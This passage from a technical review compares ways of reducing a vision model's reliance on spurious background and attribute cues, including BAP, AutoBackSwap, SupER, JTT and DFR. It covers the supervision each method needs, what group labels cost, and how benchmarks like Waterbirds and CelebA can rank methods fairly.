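| AFR | 89.1% | – | 91.3% | – |
| DFR | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Data-matched control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP, linear classifier | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP loses almost nothing when the minority images disappear. With the largest encoders, it reached 94.0% for CLIP and 95.6% for SigLIP 2.

### Where BAP's gain comes from

BAP uses counterexamples, although the Waterbirds training set has none. Its backgrounds, which include oceans, ponds and rainforests, come from Places365, the photo collection also used for the Waterbirds backgrounds. Its birds are essentially the Waterbirds training birds, because they come from the same collection with the validation and test images removed. Pasting the birds onto the backgrounds at random puts many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so these combinations don't have to be photographed.

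The data-matched control used the same images but scored 20 points lower on CLIP, so the anchors seem to matter. The size of the gap depends on the encoder, though. Zaazou and Thomas repeated the test with four sets of pretrained CLIP weights. BAP scored between 91.1% and 92.2%, while the control ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%. With OpenAI's original weights, BAP led by only 3.7 points.

Averaging is also less important on Waterbirds than the theory suggests. With a single background per anchor, BAP still reached 87.1%. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, BAP reached 90.2%. Most of the gain seems to come from training the encoder to ignore a changing background. But the random vectors discarded CLIP's information about individual species, and worst-group accuracy with them fell to 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of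 similar birds from CounterAnimal.

The full method transfers to real photographs much better. Compared with a linear classifier on unmodified embeddings, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points on both CounterAnimal pairs. Zaazou and Thomas also trained an encoder on cut-out vehicles, then used it to tell cars from trucks in photographs where background and class were perfectly correlated. Worst-group accuracy rose by 30 points, even though the cut-outs included no trucks.

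This approach requires someone to know that the background is the cue and to separate the objects from it. The cut-outs can be rough. Masks with too much or too little of the bird gave 89.9% and 90.5%, and plain rectangles gave 82.5%. Fifty birds were nearly enough if each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds.

The encoder also becomes much worse at recognizing scenes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on pictures of oceans and from 93% to 0% on classrooms, while LTC preserved most of CLIP's ability to name the background. The encoder also has to stay frozen afterwards, because fine-tuning it on the skewed dataset sharply lowered worst-group accuracy again.

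### Swapping backgrounds without a concept method

Roder and Schweighofer show that a simpler approach can do as well. Their method, AutoBackSwap, creates the missing combinations of bird and background from the training images. They mark which patches show the bird in 287 images, about 6% of the training set, and train a small network to do the same for the rest. They then cut out the birds, fill the holes with an image generator, and paste the birds onto random backgrounds, varying their size, position and angle. Finally, they train a ResNet-50 on the results with ERM.

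AutoBackSwap doesn't need background labels because it uses the class as a proxy for the background, drawing equally often from the backgrounds of waterbird and landbird images. This works best when class and background are perfectly correlated, because the class then identifies the background exactly.

With no minority images in the training data, AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%, about the same as BAP. It used only ordinary training and no concept directions. An earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which also changes foregrounds and backgrounds, reached 79.1% in the same experiments, even though it used the true outline of every bird.

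This makes BAP's data-matched control look weak, since the control also trained on pasted birds with a classification loss. It may have scored lower because, after training it on the pasted pictures, Zaazou and Thomas fitted its final classifier on the skewed dataset, where any background information left in the embeddings predicts the class perfectly. AutoBackSwap's classifier never trains on the original pairing alone. BAP's advantage over ordinary training on pasted pictures might therefore shrink if the control skipped that last step. However, one BAP encoder can serve several tasks with the same kind of object.

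### SupER: one word about the task

Liu and colleagues' method, SupER, uses a superclass, a broader category that includes all the classes, such as "bird" for waterbirds and landbirds. The word "bird" can't distinguish the two classes, but it settles the question in the thought experiment because, with it, we know that the labels describe birds.

SupER works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap of the parts of each training image that CLIP uses to match it with the text "a bird".
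2. Train a ResNet-50 to turn the image into two sets of features. A second network has to reconstruct the image from them, and a penalty encourages the features to vary independently.
3. Train one classifier on each set. Penalize the first if its heatmap differs from CLIP's, and the second if its heatmap differs from the reverse of CLIP's.
4. Discard the second classifier and use the first to make predictions.

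The second classifier can use the background information, so the first doesn't need to. SupER also penalizes large weights in the first classifier so that that classifier relies on many features of the bird.

SupER reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy when trained without minority images, compared with 46.4% for ERM and 62.1% for the best of the other methods tested. On standard Waterbirds, it reached 84.4%, below both group DRO and DFR. It reached 77.6% on the version of MetaShift where DISC reached 73.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

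Liu and colleagues compare SupER with an ERM model trained and tested on birds with the background removed. SupER comes close to that model's score of 83.0%, but this apparent limit probably reflects how Liu and colleagues trained the model more than how much information the birds contain. BAP and AutoBackSwap both exceed 90%, and Kirichenko and colleagues got 95.5% from birds on a grey background.

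SupER is sensitive to the chosen word. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 44.8 points, to roughly 35%, which is worse than ERM. "Waterfowl" and "songbird", which each describe only some of the birds, lowered it by no more than 1.2 points. Accuracy apparently depends on where CLIP's heatmap falls, which a user would have to check by inspecting some heatmaps.

### Prior knowledge in place of group labels

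Group labels would add no information on this dataset because the class already determines them. Useful supervision describes the task rather than individual images. It can be a word, a filtered list of concepts or outlines of a few dozen birds, and it takes far less work than labelling 4,795 images.

More precise knowledge seems to give better results. BEE, which only filters out words that belong to the class, reached 57.9%. SupER, which uses CLIP's rough estimate of where the bird is, reached 79.7%, and the two methods that use outlines of birds exceeded 90%. BEE and BAP used different encoders, which may explain part of the difference. But SupER and AutoBackSwap both used a ResNet-50 and still differ by 12.5 points.

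Prior knowledge is harder to check than group labels. If the held-out images have the same perfect pairing, a classifier that uses only the background can get all of them right, so a user who typed "animal" would see no sign of a problem in the validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues could notice the problem because their validation and test sets contained the missing groups. They also used the validation set to decide when to stop training, so a user with no counterexamples might get less than 79.7%.

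With even a modest number of counterexamples, DFR can perform about as well as BAP. Using balanced validation images, it reached 91.3% with CLIP on standard Waterbirds, within a point of BAP. These methods may therefore be unnecessary when it is possible to collect a few hundred photographs of birds in unusual places.

The knowledge also has to separate the cue from the class. An outline can separate a bird from a lake, but not gender from hair color, because both belong to the person. Zaazou and Thomas accept that BAP would not work on CelebA for this reason. BAP did help when gender was the class and the background was the cue, in pictures of men and women pasted into kitchens and construction sites. With CLIP and a perfect correlation, it reached 74.7%, compared with 64.6% for the data-matched control. The word "human" has the same limitation as an outline. Liu and colleagues improved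 JTT on standard CelebA from 80.7% to 83.8% by adding SupER, but that training set includes 1,387 blond men. BEE's 10.4% is the only one of these results for CelebA without blond men.

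## Counting the supervision and comparing fairly

A method that uses no group labels can still depend on knowledge of the spurious cue. This knowledge can come from group labels on training or validation images, a person or language model that names a concept, or outside models and images. The table lists what the main methods use on Waterbirds. "Tuning" includes deciding when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels, training | Group labels, validation | Other human or language-model input | Outside models or images | Network |
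|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, subsampling, reweighting | All images | Tuning | – | – | ResNet-50 |
| JTT | None | Tuning | – | – | ResNet-50 |
| DFR | None | Fitting and tuning | – | – | ResNet-50 |
| JSE | All images or a subset | Testing directions | – | – | ResNet-50 |
| RR-ClArC | At least some images | Tuning | – | – | ResNet-18 |
| DISC | All images | Tuning | Person picks concept categories | Stable Diffusion | ResNet-50 |
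| Concept DRO | None | None | Person describes the cue | Stable Diffusion | ResNet-50 |
| NeuronTune | None | None | – | – | ResNet-50 |
| SupER | None | Tuning | Person names a superclass | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
| AutoBackSwap | None | None | Person marks birds in 287 images | Image generator | ResNet-50 |
| Calibrated projection | None | None | Person describes the cue | – | CLIP |
| RoboShot | None | None | Language model names the cue | Language model | CLIP |
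| TextSpan | None | None | Person picks heads | ChatGPT descriptions | CLIP |
| LTC | None | Finding heads | Language model describes the birds | GPT-4o | CLIP |
| BEE | None | None | Language model filters keywords | Captioning model | CLIP |

Only NeuronTune has no entry in the four middle columns. The last column matters too, because CLIP brings in knowledge from its pretraining.

### What validation labels are worth

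JTT uses group labels only to choose its settings, but it depends on them heavily. *Just Train Twice* compares tuning by worst-group accuracy, which needs group labels, with tuning by average accuracy, which doesn't. It includes two other methods that train without group labels. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side and gives the second more weight on images that the first finds hard. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on whichever images currently have the highest loss. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

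| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

JTT tuned without validation group labels does worse than ERM tuned with them, which reached 72.6% and 47.2% in the same experiments. Tuning by average accuracy tends to select weaker penalties and longer training, which help the network memorize minority images.

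Methods that train with group labels also need them for tuning. Idrissi and colleagues found that tuning by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling, averaged over two image and two text datasets. Subsampling with group labels only in the training set averaged 68.4%, while reweighting the classes with group labels only in the validation set averaged 76.2%. The validation set is therefore probably the better choice for someone who can label only one of the two, and it is also much smaller in Waterbirds and CelebA.

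Class labels can sometimes replace group labels in deciding when to stop training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared stopping rules on six datasets with an ideal rule that always picks the highest worst-group accuracy. On average, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the ideal when training stopped at peak worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when it stopped at peak overall accuracy.

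But the worst-class rule can fail badly. If the validation set were as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95%. This problem would show up on the real validation set, where backgrounds are evenly split. The rule's success also depends on the method, since on CelebA it worked for NeuronTune but not for JTT.

### How few labels are enough

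JTT can work with a small part of the validation set. *Just Train Twice* reports 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of it (119 images, of which about 13 would be waterbirds on land), but 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was still enough. Delzer and Bender's datasets have two validation images per minority group, well below what was enough for JTT on either benchmark.

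DFR can also work with few minority images. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) started with a balanced set, with 92 images per group for CelebA, and gradually replaced images from the worst groups with others of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group images (23 blond men on CelebA) preserved an average of 67% of the improvement over ERM across four datasets.

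They also retrained the last layer on held-out images with only the classes balanced, which needs no group labels for fitting. This reached 92.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as their version of DFR (92.4%), but 73.7% on CelebA, where their DFR reached 87.0%. The Waterbirds result depends on the evenly split validation set. Just adding half of that set to the training images raised ERM from 72.4% to 81.6%, while the same step on CelebA gained 0.4 points.

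SELF labels the held-out images on which the trained network and an earlier version of it disagree most, then fine-tunes the last layer on them. It needs as few as 20 class labels. SELF reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, while picking images at random gave 91.1% and 80.2%. The random result on CelebA had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, so it is unclear how much the selection rule helps.

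SELF still uses group labels for tuning, although LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of them is enough. On Waterbirds, that would be about six images, which is too few to measure accuracy on four groups. The 1% is probably enough because SELF's settings don't matter much.

### What the labels cost on Waterbirds

Suppose a person takes five seconds to look at a picture and record its background.

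| Supervision | Labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation sets | 5,994 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Training set | 4,795 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Validation set | 1,199 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A tenth of the validation set | 119 | 10 minutes |
| One named cue | A few sentences | A few minutes |

The validation set seems to require little labeling only because Sagawa and colleagues had already balanced its backgrounds. With the training set's proportions, it would contain 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. If every image already had a class label, finding 133 would require checking the backgrounds of about 2,640 waterbirds, and finding 133 landbirds on water would require checking about 2,660 landbirds. The total of about 5,300 background labels is more than the whole training set would need.

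Naming a cue takes no longer for a large dataset than for a small one, whereas labelling CelebA's 162,770 training images at five seconds each would take 226 hours. But the user still needs labelled counterexamples to check whether the repair worked. With 50 waterbirds on land, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the data is as skewed as the training set, finding those 50 means checking about 1,000 waterbirds, which takes 83 minutes. Naming a cue and doing even this rough check on one group therefore takes nearly as long as labelling the validation set.

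### Labels for the wrong attribute

Accurate labels don't help if they describe the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex didn't close the gap. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were more common in one sex.

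They recreated this situation in three image datasets and one text dataset. In each, a spurious attribute matches the class in 95% of one subgroup's examples and 80% of the other's. A model that relies on the attribute will probably perform differently on the two subgroups, which might lead a user to try balancing them. Each combination of subgroup and class already makes up a quarter of the data, so balancing these combinations changes nothing, and 87.5% of the examples still follow the spurious pattern.

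Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models using four repair methods, including group DRO, and many definitions of the subgroups. With some definitions, the results were worse than with no repair. The researchers link success to how closely reweighting the subgroups can match the unbiased test data. In some cases, the best way to make a model fairer to one set of subgroups was to balance a different set.

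Concept-based repair could fail in the same way. A user who sees a gap between men and women might project out gender but leave the model's reliance on chest drains intact.

### Traps in published comparisons

A weaker method can look better because it uses a stronger network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when they replaced the usual ImageNet pretraining with pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, and rose again with an even larger dataset. So when a CLIP method outscores group DRO on a ResNet-50, the difference may come from pretraining.

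**Baselines with weaker labels.** In the main results of *Change is Hard*, group DRO reaches only 73.1% on Waterbirds and 68.3% on CelebA. These experiments assume the groups are unknown, so group DRO treats each class as a group. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, followed the same protocol with group labels and got 84.8% and 87.2%. The lower figures fairly test group DRO without group labels, but they are misleading as a baseline for its usual form, which uses them. DFR's 51.9% on CLIP came from predicted groups, so it can mislead in the same way.

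Gains are hard to interpret without absolute accuracies because they depend on the ERM baseline. JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds is 26.7 points above the standard ERM result of Sagawa and colleagues, 14.1 above the one in JTT's own paper, and 1.2 above that of Idrissi and colleagues. A classifier can also remain poor after a large gain, as happened with BEE.

### Whether the benchmarks can rank methods

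The results of even a careful comparison on one dataset may not hold on another. Bell and colleagues analyzed published results for many robust training methods and found only a mild correlation between worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

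They propose three tests for a benchmark. ERM should do much better on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they compute

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ERM model)]

Both probabilities are for the correct labels of the worst group's test images. K is near zero when balancing the groups makes little difference and rises the more balancing helps, so a high K means that the spurious correlation is a major source of difficulty. The table shows four image benchmarks. The second and third columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The fourth measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, and higher values are better in that column.

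| Benchmark | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| MetaShift | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

ImageNetBG, which measures reliance on backgrounds across nine classes, fails all three tests. Waterbirds and CelebA do well, but Bell and colleagues still advise against using CelebA because its binary gender labels, which outside annotators assigned, could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

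A benchmark can pass these tests and still fail to separate the best methods. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and the same K. Reweighting came first on Citybirds, with 90.5% to 88.5% for LISA, which blends pairs of training images. On Waterbirds, LISA came first, with 87.0% to 86.7% for reweighting. The two datasets pose almost the same problem, so the order of these methods probably means little.

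Bell and colleagues recommend computing K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this gave the best or tied-best result on five of eight datasets. But averaged over all eight, it scored only about 0.3 points higher than always using group DRO, while always resampling scored 0.8 points higher than group DRO. A close match in K is therefore weak evidence for choosing one method over another.

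Waterbirds and CelebA also combine spurious correlation with class imbalance, because one class in each dataset is much rarer than the other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where spurious correlation was the main problem, and by 11.9 points where the main problem was class imbalance. Balancing didn't help when some attribute values were rare or missing from training. None of the 20 methods they tested edits concepts, neurons or attention heads, so it is unknown whether concept-based repair follows the same pattern.

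Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure. In the same study, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, so a larger share of their predictions of that class were wrong. In a diagnostic model, this could mean more false alarms. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

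### Designing a fair test

A fair test should apply every method to the same biased network, as Delzer and Bender did, and also run group DRO from the start of training. Every method should get several training runs and the same number of tuning attempts.

The label budget should cover training and validation together. One could compare methods at zero, 100 and 1,000 group labels, drawn from data as skewed as the training set, and allow each method to use the labels in any way. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group labels should use them to improve the model, not just to tune it. Named concepts, outside images and language models should have their own column in the results, since there is no obvious way to convert them into an equivalent number of labels.

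ERM alone is too weak a baseline for methods that use no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues trained a model on 95% of the data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points and used no group labels, even for tuning. But it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, so a fair test should include both class-balanced ERM and last-layer retraining.

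Each concept-based method also needs a random-concept control, which replaces the chosen directions, neurons or heads with the same number of random ones and repeats everything else, including any retraining and tuning. It should report the average and spread over many random draws, because the best of a few draws can look like a successful repair. A second control should repeat the retraining without the edit.

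The datasets should cover different values of K and include one without counterexamples and one where the cue and the class belong to the same object, as hair and gender do. Jo and colleagues suggest also testing with wrong class labels concentrated in the minority groups. The test groups also have to be large enough. If two methods score about 90% and make independent errors, the worst group needs about 1,800 images for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error. That group has 642 images in Waterbirds and 180 in CelebA.

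At least one dataset should have no usable cue, to measure how much harm an unnecessary repair does. Bell and colleagues built a suitable one from pictures of animals and plants in Asia and Europe. The supposed cue is the continent, but a linear classifier on pretrained features could not predict the continent better than chance.
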